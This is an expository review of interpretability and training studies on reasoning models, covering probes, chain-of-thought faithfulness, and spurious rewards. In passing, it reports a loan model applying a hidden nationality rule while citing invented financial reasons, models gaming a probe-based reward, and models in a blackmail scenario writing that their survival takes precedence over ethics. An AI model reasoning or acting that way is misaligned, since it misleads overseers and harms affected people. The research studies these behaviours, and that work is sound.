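Most problems do not state the answer in the prompt, so a model has no target to look back at. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied six reasoning models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on such problems. Only QwQ-32B had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, while the other five had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

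The researchers divided each chain of thought into passages at words such as "wait" and "double-check". They used another language model to find the intermediate answer in each passage and compare it with the known answer. They then trained a probe to predict whether the intermediate answer was correct from the activations at the end of the passage.

The probes' accuracy ranged from 62% to 91%, depending on the model and the type of problem. These figures need a baseline, because strong models are usually right. For an eight-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, the probe was 80% accurate, but about 77% of the intermediate answers in its training data were correct, so a probe that always guessed "correct" would have done almost as well. The AUC is more informative because it does not depend on the share of correct answers. These are the results for the same model when a probe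 trained on one set of problems was tested on another:

| Probe trained on | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | AIME | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probes transferred well between the two easier kinds of mathematics but poorly from mathematics to logic. If the model had a single internal signal for "this breaks a rule", we would expect better transfer. The logic probe did surprisingly well on mathematics, though its probabilities were badly calibrated there, so the signals in the two subjects have something in common.

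Zhang and colleagues also found that information about an answer's correctness was present before the model had written it. This information cannot come from checking the answer, but it might reflect how hard the problem is or how well the attempt is going.

They then used the probe to stop the model as soon as it rated an intermediate answer as at least 85% likely to be correct. This saved about 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.2%. With a threshold of 90%, the saving was 19% and accuracy did not change. So the model often carried on after its activations already indicated a correct answer. The survey by Hu and colleagues describes similar behaviour in written reflection, which rarely does more than confirm the earlier answer.

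Even if these activations hold the result of a check, that result often did not determine what the model did next. But the model may have continued reasoning simply because it had learned to imitate long chains of thought, and rechecking a correct answer does no harm beyond using more tokens.

### How much the probes show

Later work gives reason for caution about what these probes detect. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested two reasoning models of four and eight billion parameters. Their probe predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUC of 0.81. A classifier using only eleven features of the text, such as sentence lengths and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. Most of the probe's performance could therefore be matched without using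 the model's hidden states.

Subhnil and colleagues also tested whether probes can find the step where an attempt goes wrong. They looked for that step by restarting the model from many points in each failed attempt and recording how often it still reached the right answer. In some attempts, the chance of recovery dropped to almost nothing at a particular step. At the end of these attempts, the larger model's probe still rated 81% of them as more likely right than wrong. For the smaller model, they trained a probe to find the step where recovery became unlikely, and it never did better than a rule based only on text length. A mechanism that tested each step against a rule ought to leave a trace at the step that fails. These probes did not reveal one, though other probes or layers might.

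Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether models use the information that such probes detect. They predicted errors with an AUC of 0.95 in a three-billion-parameter model and 0.85 in a seven-billion-parameter model that imitates DeepSeek-R1. They then tried to use the signal to improve two models that had no reasoning training. Steering away from the error direction raised accuracy by at most four percentage points. Blending in activations from a correct solution at half strength reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

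Yuan, Su and colleagues conclude that the signal indicates errors but has no causal effect. The patching result only weakly supports this, because the activations came from a different text and may simply have disrupted the model. The researchers also did not try these interventions on the reasoning model.

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found the same gap on Countdown in a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*. Training their half-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning raised their probe's AUC from 0.91 to 0.98, but steering along the probe's direction changed the model's accuracy no more than steering in random directions did.

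This result is compatible with that of Lee and colleagues, who could change their model's verdict by steering. They steered while the model was judging an attempt and measured the effect on its judgement. Yeung and Ramaswamy steered at the end of the reasoning and measured whether the answer was correct, and making a model more confident does not correct its arithmetic.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also trained models to maximise the probe's score instead of the real reward. The average score rose to 0.99 while accuracy collapsed. One of these models, asked to make 62 from 97, 11 and 46, answered (97 − 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice and equals 137. The probe had learned to recognise a style of writing that usually accompanied correct answers, such as working "step by step". Its nearly perfect AUC on ordinary answers did not mean that it detected whether an answer used the numbers correctly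 or reached the target.

### Silent corrections in larger models

The 2026 studies of larger reasoning models do not trace a checking circuit as Lee and colleagues did, but Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They studied four models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, three of which imitate DeepSeek-R1. They inserted a mistake such as 3 + 4 = 6 at the start of the chain of thought and let the model continue.

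On school mathematics, the three imitating models carried the mistake through to the end of their reasoning but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6%. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, openly corrected it in 43% of cases and gave the right answer without correcting it in 20%.

One explanation is that the models ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem again while writing the answer. Phan and colleagues tested this by hiding the question, so that a model had only the faulty reasoning to work from, and still found silent corrections. This makes it less likely that the models solved the whole problem again, but they could still have redone the faulty sum from the numbers in the text.

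The models were much worse at silently correcting their own mistakes. When the eight-billion-parameter model's own reasoning ended in a wrong answer on school mathematics, its final answer was right only about 11% of the time. A model usually would not have made an inserted mistake itself, but it may repeat its own mistakes when it recalculates.

Phan and colleagues looked for a mechanism by subtracting the average activations during ordinary correct answers from the average during silent corrections. In two of the models, the resulting direction favours words such as "Wait", "Nope" and "wrongly". When steered along this direction, Qwen3-4B recovered from nearly 90% of inserted mistakes, up from 77%. Steering it the opposite way lowered the share to just above 50%. The direction therefore affects error correction, but these results do not show which parts of the network make the comparisons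 or what they compare.

Work on the full DeepSeek-R1 suggests why checking is hard to trace. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that linear probes on single positions could barely predict the model's final answer to multiple-choice questions, while probes that combined many positions succeeded. In the Countdown model, researchers could find the information needed for a check just before the verdict. If that information is also spread across many positions in R1, they cannot count on finding it in one place.

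Training can make models better at checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models trained to judge solutions became much more accurate at it, including when another model had written the solutions. This improvement doesn't show how the models judge a solution.

### Matching a target and testing a constraint

Explicit rule-checking requires a model to represent the rule, apply it to any items that fill its roles, and act on the result. The Countdown model clearly acts on the result, since switching off three attention heads makes it reject correct solutions and keep searching. The mechanism also seems general, because the same heads mattered across 300 puzzles. But the model appears to check only that the number at the end of the line equals the target, which is only part of the puzzle's rule.

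Two lines from another of the model's traces illustrate the difference. The task was to make 46 from 3, 87 and 38:

| Attempt | Value the model wrote | True value | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 − 38 − 3 | 113 | 46 | not 46 |
| 38 + 38 − 3 | 73 | 73 | not 46 |

The first attempt is a correct solution, but the model miscalculated its value and rejected it. If the model had checked the expression itself, it would have accepted the attempt, whereas comparing the written result with the target would lead to the same rejection. The second attempt uses 38 twice and leaves out 87, but the model mentions only the target in its tag. The attempt would fail anyway because 73 is not 46, so we cannot tell whether the model noticed the repetition.

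A program can test the value and the use of the numbers separately, as the monitor in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) does. A model would need different information for each test:

| Check | What the model has to compare | Evidence in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| The result equals the target | Two numbers in the text | Shown causally in the Countdown model |
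| The expression uses each number once | Every number in the expression with the puzzle's list, keeping track of earlier uses | Not shown |
| The arithmetic is right | The written result with a recalculated one | Models correct some errors, but the mechanism is unknown |
| A proof step is valid | The step with a rule of inference that the prompt does not state | Not shown |

To check that an expression uses each number once, a model has to track which numbers have already appeared. When it reaches the second 38, finding 38 in the prompt is not enough, because the expression has already used that number. Attention heads could in principle attend to an earlier 38 on the same line, much as other heads attend to the target. They would also have to allow for puzzles that supply the same number twice, and some mechanism would have to detect that 87 is missing.

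A model could also satisfy this constraint almost all the time without checking it. If it usually rearranges the given numbers and changes the signs between them, most of its attempts will use each number once. It would violate the constraint only when it departs from this pattern, as it did with 38 + 38 − 3.

Checking arithmetic is harder than matching because the correct result may not be in the text. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied this in four small models without reasoning training. The models read short solutions such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples" and judged whether they were valid. The researchers found attention heads that respond when the digits of the sum's result match those of the final answer.

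These heads help when an error makes the two numbers differ, but not when both contain the same error, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." One model with 1.5 billion parameters judged about 60% of cases correctly when the numbers differed, but only 12% when they had the same error. Yet all four models always calculated the sums correctly when they had to supply the result themselves.

The check fails because the comparison takes place in the middle layers, before the correct sum becomes readable in later ones. When Bertolazzi and colleagues copied activations from layer 22 back into layer 1, accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points.

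A chain of thought could solve this problem. If a reasoning model writes the sum out again, the correct result appears in the text, and the middle layers would only have to match it against the earlier result instead of checking the arithmetic. The model could check the number constraint in the same way if it listed the numbers it had used, but the Countdown model's fixed format has no place for such a list.

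Checking a proof step can be harder still. Suppose a proof states that every square is a rectangle and that a certain shape is a rectangle, and concludes that the shape is a square. Every term in the conclusion occurs in the premises, so matching words would not reveal the error. The model has to know that the first premise does not imply that every rectangle is a square, and the prompt does not say so. Lee and colleagues expect checks that rely on general knowledge to use similar regions of the model's activations, but call this speculation.

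Phan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on such checks. Steering along their direction made models about five percentage points better at finding the faulty step in solutions to olympiad-level problems. However, they derived the direction from arithmetic errors in school mathematics, and steering sometimes made Qwen3-4B reject correct steps. Steering may have made the models more likely to reject any step, regardless of the rule it was supposed to follow.

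## Whether the written steps produce the answer

Writing a sum out again can help a model check it only if the model uses what it wrote. Readers tend to assume the model does, because the answer follows steps that seem to derive it.

Reading a model's chain of thought is not enough to establish which rules it uses to reach its answer. The model can state a rule and apply it correctly in the text while a cue in the prompt determines its answer. It can also follow a rule almost without exception and never write it down.

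### Cutting the reasoning short

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues measure how much an answer depends on the text before it. They cut off a chain of thought of T tokens after its first k tokens and make the model answer at once. They call p_k the probability that the model now gives the answer it gave after the full text. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is the average divergence between these probabilities and p_T, the probability after the full text:

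CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(p_k, p_T), with k running from 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two probabilities p and q of the same event, it equals

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) measures uncertainty. With logarithms to base 2, JS is 0 when the probabilities are equal and 1 when one of them is 0 and the other is 1. (Natural logarithms make every value about 30% smaller.)

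Suppose we cut two chains of thought at three evenly spaced points, the last of which is the end:

| Text kept | Chain A: probability | Chain A: divergence | Chain B: probability | Chain B: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.20 | 0.397 | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Two thirds | 0.50 | 0.147 | 0.88 | 0.001 |
| All | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| CIR (average) | | 0.18 | | 0.002 |

Both chains end with the model 90% likely to give its answer. In chain B, the answer was nearly settled after a third of the text, so the rest contributed little.

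CIR can be low even when part of the text determines the answer. For example, if the first 5 of 100 tokens raise the answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.9, CIR is only about 0.03.

Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader could get the answer from the chain of thought. The researchers delete the answer from the chain of thought and give the rest to another language model, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if that model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. This test is lenient because a chain of thought can omit steps and still point to one answer.

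Yu and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on each of 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles that programs can grade. Sufficiency fell on 17 of the tasks. Causal importance fell on 19 and ended below 0.1 on 18. It rose on some tasks, including Countdown, which makes sense because that puzzle requires trying several combinations. A different model, trained on Futoshiki, a number puzzle with strict rules, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt.

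If the written reasoning does not matter on the low-scoring tasks, a model should learn them equally well without it. The researchers tested this by training the model again to answer directly. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the model that wrote out its reasoning did about 5 percentage points worse than the one that did not. On tasks where at least one score was high, it did 18 points better.

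Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 points. On the hardest problems in the MATH collection, however, accuracy rose by only 45 points, from 11% to 56%, and CIR still rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The increases may depend on whether a task needs intermediate work, which many of the Reasoning Gym tasks evidently do not.

One of two remedies Yu and colleagues found was to show the model a few worked solutions by a stronger model before reinforcement learning. They tried this on eight tasks where both CIR and SR had been close to zero, including a small Sudoku. With 64 worked solutions, CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Accuracy also improved.

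The other remedy was to add CIR or SR to the reward. Rewarding either one generally raised both and left accuracy about the same. A model could earn the CIR reward by getting worse at answering early, without reasoning any better. But SR also rose, and the new traces contained more concrete steps and calculations, which is evidence against this explanation.

### A rule the model follows but never writes

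Written steps can affect the answer without revealing the rule behind it. In *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary write-up from 2025, Arditi and colleagues used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter chat model to decide on fictional loan applications. They gave the model each applicant's age, gender, nationality, education, job, income and expenses, and asked it to assess whether the applicant would repay. But the reward for a correct decision depended only on nationality. The model had to approve Canadians and reject Americans.

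After training, the model's decisions on 2,000 new applications matched this rule 99.5% of the time. Its responses never gave nationality as a reason. They mentioned nationality 44% of the time, about as often as before training, mostly when summarising the application. Otherwise they gave ordinary financial reasons, adjusted to fit the decision. In one pair, the applicants differed only in nationality, and each spent $1,090 a year more than they earned. The model described the deficit as minor for the Canadian and as a serious risk for the American.

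The researchers then took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality. They changed the nationality in the prompt, kept the reasoning word for word, and had the model decide again. If the model had simply looked up the nationality when deciding, it would have reversed every decision. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same.

In those cases the model broke the rule that it otherwise followed almost perfectly. The rule probably takes effect while the model is writing, so that nationality determines whether the text is favourable, and the text then determines the decision. Because the trace led to the decision without stating the rule, a reader would conclude that the model weighs income against expenses.

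When Arditi and colleagues kept the reasoning but let the model add to it, 75% of decisions stayed the same. When they kept only the first half and let the model write the rest, 37% did. Nationality therefore seems to influence the wording throughout the reasoning.

One commenter on the write-up objected that the model may decide based on the applicant's nationality before it writes anything, then store that decision in the text because doing so is convenient. On this account, the model's dependence on the text is fragile and would fade with longer or more varied training. Another commenter noted that the reasoning often ends with a verdict, such as that the applicant is likely to repay, so keeping all of the reasoning nearly determines the decision.

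A follow-up experiment in *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025) partly supports the first objection. When the model decided without writing any reasoning, it followed the nationality rule 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% with a prompt that asked only for a decision, compared with 50% for guessing. The model can often apply the rule directly from the application, but when the application and the written reasoning conflict, its decision usually follows the reasoning.

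*Vestigial reasoning in RL* also offers a reason why the rule never appeared. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen text that the model already writes, and this model hardly ever cited nationality to begin with. Its earlier training as a chat model probably discouraged it from citing nationality, but no reward in this experiment did, unlike in experiments that penalise what a model writes.

Social taboos cannot explain every case in which the written steps omit the rule. When the rule was to approve only people who spent more than they earned, the model's written steps discussed income constantly but still did not state the rule. They described surpluses as too small to support a loan and deficits as minor.

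Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found a similar effect in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They gave it multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They then picked 40 responses that gave this answer without mentioning the hint, copied the start of the reasoning into a prompt without the hint, and had the model finish it 100 times. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the wrong answer. The effect usually built up gradually over many sentences, because each was reasonable enough that the model did not reject it.

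### Correct routes after invalid steps

The loan model's reasoning was at least about the right applicant, but the maze experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues show that a model can benefit from writing steps that belong to a different problem.

Their traces list the operations of the A* algorithm. Each operation opens or closes a maze cell and gives its coordinates, distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal. A program replays the list and rejects the whole trace if any operation is illegal, such as entering a wall. In one experiment, the model trained on mazes whose traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. Among its correct solutions, 93.2% had valid traces on easier mazes, but only 51.8% on mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens.

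The researchers conclude that the model learned the style of the algorithm but not its mechanism. This result alone does not establish that, because a single wrong operation makes a trace invalid. An operation takes about five tokens, so a 4,000-token trace contains roughly 800 operations. A model that got one operation in 1,200 wrong would produce a fully valid trace of this length only about half the time.

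A second experiment avoids this problem. Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the training data so that each maze came with its own correct route but another maze's trace. A model trained on these swapped traces never wrote a valid one, yet it did as well as or better than a model trained on correct traces:

| Training data | Correct routes, mazes without loops | Correct routes, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
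| Correct traces | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Correct traces, then GRPO | 89.6% | 89.1% |
| Swapped traces, then GRPO | 99.5% | 98.5% |

A model trained on routes alone solved only 10.0% of mazes without loops, so writing a trace helped greatly, even when the route could not have been derived from that trace.

Accuracy dipped when the training data mixed correct and swapped traces, so the researchers suspect that consistency matters more than correctness. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper, argues from these results that we have little reason to expect outcome rewards to make traces more valid. The maze results are consistent with that argument, but in the string-rewriting experiment, traces contained few invalid steps after GRPO training.

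Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group did the maze work, suggests in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that a reasoning model mostly retrieves approximate matches from its training data, and that the intermediate text makes the right match more likely, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory. Another possible explanation is that the extra tokens let the network do computation that their wording does not reflect.

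### Dots in place of words

Researchers can test this second possibility by removing the wording. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small networks to decide whether a list contains three numbers whose digits add up to a multiple of ten in every position. The list 01, 10, 73, 27 passes because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10, and so do the second digits. With lists of 12 numbers, networks that answered immediately were right 66% of the time, while networks that first produced a row of dots were right 100% of the time.

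The dots help because the network computes activations at every position, whatever the token there. It can add a different pair of numbers at each dot and then search for a third number that completes any of the pairs, all in parallel.

The networks learned this method only when half of their training examples spelled out the additions pair by pair. Networks trained only on dots did no better than networks without dots, and neither did networks trained on written solutions in which each step depended on the last.

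In 2024, commercial models did not seem to benefit from filler such as dots. More recent models do, even without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave large open models systems of equations, such as finding 3da − 79 when ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21. Filler such as dots or counting raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 from 31% to 61% and that of Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. The researchers also tested Kimi K2.5, which has had reasoning training, but stopped it from writing out its reasoning. Filler raised its accuracy from 31% to 46%.

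Brauer and colleagues could also read intermediate values, such as the value of da, from the activations at the filler positions. To test whether the model uses them, they took pairs of problems with different intermediate values and copied these activations from one problem to the other. This changed DeepSeek V3's answer in 35% of pairs, though to the other problem's answer in only 6%. The model thus relies on what it computes at the filler positions, but most of the changed answers were wrong.

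A model can therefore carry out several steps of arithmetic without writing any of them, and it may be applying a rule that does not appear in the text. In the same study, however, when DeepSeek V3 solved the equations in words, each intermediate value became readable in its activations just before the model wrote it down. On this task, at least, the written steps followed the order of the computation.

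### When a model needs its written steps

Because a network has a fixed number of layers, dots let it do more work in parallel but not more steps in sequence. When the model writes out a result instead, it reads that result back in and can start the next step from it. Pfau and colleagues point out that some problems, such as working out the combined effect of a long series of rearrangements, should therefore be solvable with a chain of thought but not with dots.

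The main reply to the evidence so far is that a model may not need its written steps to solve a short problem but must use them to solve a long one. If so, the steps should matter most on the problems people built reasoning models to solve.

*Reasoning Theater* tests this on two large models, the full DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open 120-billion-parameter model. At many points in each chain of thought, the researchers predicted the final answer in three ways: using a probe on the activations, forcing the model to answer, and asking another language model to infer the answer from the text so far. If the probe can predict the answer long before the other language model can, the tested model is writing as though it were still undecided.

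This happened often on MMLU, a broad test that mostly requires recall, and much less on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers compared how the probe's and the reader's accuracy grew as the text went on. For R1, the difference in growth was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind its activations even on the harder questions.

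Phrases that announce a change of mind, such as those expressing a sudden realisation, appeared almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large shift. Evidence was mixed on whether the phrase and the shift occur at the same moment. The accuracy results are also only correlational, since a model's text and internal state could develop together without the text causing the change.

Difficulty alone does not seem to make the answer depend on the written steps. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied predictions of future events, which are hard but do not usually call for a long derivation. On 67% of the questions, the model's usual answer after reasoning was the same as the one it gave when it had to answer immediately. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time. The number of steps that depend on earlier steps is probably a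 better guide than difficulty to whether the written steps affect the answer.

### Resampling single sentences

Some sentences in a long derivation may contribute nothing. The simplest way to find them is to change a step and see whether the answer changes. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) does this by slightly altering the numbers in a step. Quanta Magazine reports that in this study, between 30% and 60% of the steps that open reasoning models wrote on mathematics questions had minimal effect on the answer.

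Such edits can make a step look less important than it was, because a model may silently correct the altered number, as the models studied by Phan and colleagues often did. Macar and colleagues found a related problem when they inserted sentences into a model's reasoning about whether to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern changed the outcome very little. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects.

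Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore let the model supply the alternatives. They used the same 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten hard mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For every sentence up to the point where the answer was settled, the researchers had the model continue 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, they kept only the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning. A sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of final answers:

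importance = Σ P_without(a) · ln(P_without(a) / P_with(a)), summed over the answers a

If 80% of the continuations are right with a sentence and 30% without it, and all the others give the same wrong answer, the sentence's importance is 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. The importance is 0 if the sentence doesn't change these percentages.

One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first got 20 by counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. For several sentences, the chance of a correct final answer fell steadily. It rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposed converting the number to decimal and then to binary. The model calculated that the number is 419,430 in decimal and has 19 binary digits, identified the conflict with 20, rechecked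 both calculations, and then explained that leading zeros do not count.

Forcing an answer immediately after sentence 13 misses the sentence's role, because the model has not yet done the calculation that the sentence leads to. CIR has the same weakness because it relies on forced answers. A CIR of zero would still mean that the answer never changed, but the measure can attribute the effect of an early decision to the calculations that follow from it.

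Across the problems, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had the largest effects. Calculations mattered less by this measure because the model would usually do the same calculation anyway once it had chosen a plan. The calculations may still be necessary, since resampling cannot show what would happen without a step that appears in every continuation.

The binary example comes closer to explicit rule-checking than most of the traces in these studies, because the model found a conflict and acted on it. Blocking attention to the sentence that began the recheck affected the later sentences about the conflict, which suggests that they were connected. But the model found the conflict by comparing two answers, and worked out the rule about leading zeros only afterwards, as an explanation.

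Resampling can also show that a stated principle has little effect. In the blackmail scenario, models sometimes wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." Macar and colleagues removed these sentences and regenerated the text until the idea no longer came back. This hardly changed the models' final actions. Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

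### When a trace is evidence of a rule

*Drop the Act* (2026) distinguishes three questions that people often confuse: whether a model keeps writing after it could already give the answer, whether the written premises imply the answer, and whether the written steps caused the model's computation. A good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the others. The loan model's decisions, for example, depended heavily on its text, but the reasons in that text did not consistently support them. We can see this inconsistency only by comparing the responses for two applicants, where the model counted the same deficit against one but not the other.

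Written checks are hard to assess because a successful check leaves the answer unchanged. *Drop the Act* treats everything after the first point at which the model can give the correct answer as "performative". If a model solved a problem and then verified the solution properly, the verification would therefore count as performative and add nothing to the model's CIR. To find out whether a written check has any effect, researchers have to look at cases where the check should fail.

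A trace is good evidence that a model uses a rule if three conditions hold. The model cannot reach the answer without writing the trace, and the steps are valid under the rule. Changing a fact that the rule mentions should also change the later steps and the answer as the rule requires, while changing an irrelevant fact should not affect them. The swapped maze traces fail on validity, and the loan traces fail on the response to changed facts. An audit like the one in the string-rewriting experiment shows that the steps are valid, but not that the other two conditions hold.

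A trace that meets all these conditions is still evidence about the model and its text together, so the rule that connects the steps might exist only in the text. That would count as following a rule in the written steps but not as representing one internally, and it would be good enough for many purposes.

It is hard to say how often the strongest models meet these conditions. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw chains of thought, according to Quanta Magazine, so outside researchers have to run most of these tests on weaker open models.

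## Whether the rules in a reward or constraint are what the model learns

An advantage of open models is that outside researchers can train the same model several times, changing only the reward, and compare the results. If a model learns the rule in its reward, a reward with a different rule, or with no rule, should produce a different model.

### Rewards that ignore the right answer

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model with extra pretraining on mathematics. They trained it by GRPO with five different rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model solved 49.4% of them before training.

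| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | It matches the known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | It matches the most common of 64 answers the model gave before training | 27.1 |
| Wrong | The same, using only questions where the most common answer is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A virtual coin comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | It contains an answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

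The random reward contains no rule, yet training with it produced most of the improvement that the correct reward did. The wrong reward was given only for mistakes, but the model still made far fewer mistakes on the test after training.

Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward still reinforced largely sound reasoning. They also point out that the model had to state a readable answer to earn any reward. A third possibility is that the model earned the reward for wrong answers by learning to give its most common answer more consistently, and on test problems that answer is often right. In that case the model would have learned a rule that fits the reward, though not one anybody intended.

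The same rewards helped other model families much less. Two OLMo2 models improved significantly only with the correct reward. With the random and wrong rewards, OLMo2 and Llama models mostly stayed the same or got worse.

### Habits that a random reward can bring out

Unusually, Qwen2.5-Math-7B included Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. These solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for solutions in words alone. Training with the random reward eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. Forcing the model to begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training.

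The general-purpose version, Qwen2.5-7B, was more accurate without code (61.5%) than with it (39.9%). When training steered it away from code, about 94% of its gain came from problems where it had switched from code to words. Much of these rewards' effect therefore came from changing how often a model used a method it already had, as the pretraining view would predict.

Writing code explains only part of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer that contained Python, the format reward stopped helping the model, but rewarding wrong answers worked as well as before on MATH-500. The model is also unusually sensitive to its prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post from the same project, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved the model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt.

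Surprisingly, a random reward can still push a model in a particular direction. GRPO compares answers within a group, so when rewards are random, a good answer is as likely to score below a bad one as above it, and the pushes should cancel on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, the limit GRPO places on each update.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues illustrate this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) with a limit of 20%. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a permitted band from 0.4 to 0.6. If its probability rises above the band, updates that would raise it further are ignored, but updates that lower it still apply. Below the band, the reverse happens, and the two corrections roughly cancel. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the top of the band is 1.02, which no probability can reach. The token therefore never gets the downward correction, and the net effect of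 training is to make it more likely. In this way, a random reward can reinforce what the model was already likely to write.

When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, the gains no longer appeared reliably, and results varied by chance from run to run. But Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate bounds on the bias from clipping and conclude that it provides no meaningful learning signal. In their account, clipping makes a model's output more predictable, which does not by itself make it more accurate. They cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm. The mechanism remains unsettled, but on either account the random grader has no rule for the model to learn.

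### Test problems in the training data

Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 had probably seen the test, which is a simpler reason to doubt the gains. When they gave Qwen2.5-7B only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", it completed the MATH-500 question word for word ("2²⁴ a perfect nth power?") and gave the right answer, 7.

Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and reached the right answer in 53.6%. The rates for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems from May 2025, Qwen's rate of exact completion fell to zero.

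Wu, Zhang and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that could not have leaked, such as long expressions with random fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others. With the correct reward, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. With the random reward, training was unstable and brought small gains at most, which shrank as the calculations grew from five steps to ten. With an inverted reward, performance collapsed.

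The "correct" reward in this experiment was not a strict check, however. Exact answers with many decimals are so rare that the model would have earned almost nothing from one, so the researchers gave credit for being close:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the right one (the full formula adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid dividing by zero). If the right answer is 100, an answer of 100.5 earns a reward of about 0.75, and 102 earns 0.49. A model could therefore increase its reward by estimating better. The experiment shows that the information in the reward mattered, but not whether the model learned exact arithmetic or something closer to the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found.

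*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the network layers through which spurious rewards trigger memorised answers. It treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. But a model might also get such a question right because it reasons better, so this definition assumes part of what needs explaining.

Leakage probably explains much of the MATH-500 result, but perhaps not all of it. Chen and colleagues report similar gains from spurious rewards in the Llama and QwQ families, whereas Shao and colleagues had found almost none for Llama. Some of the models Chen and colleagues used had been trained on other models' output, which might explain the disagreement.

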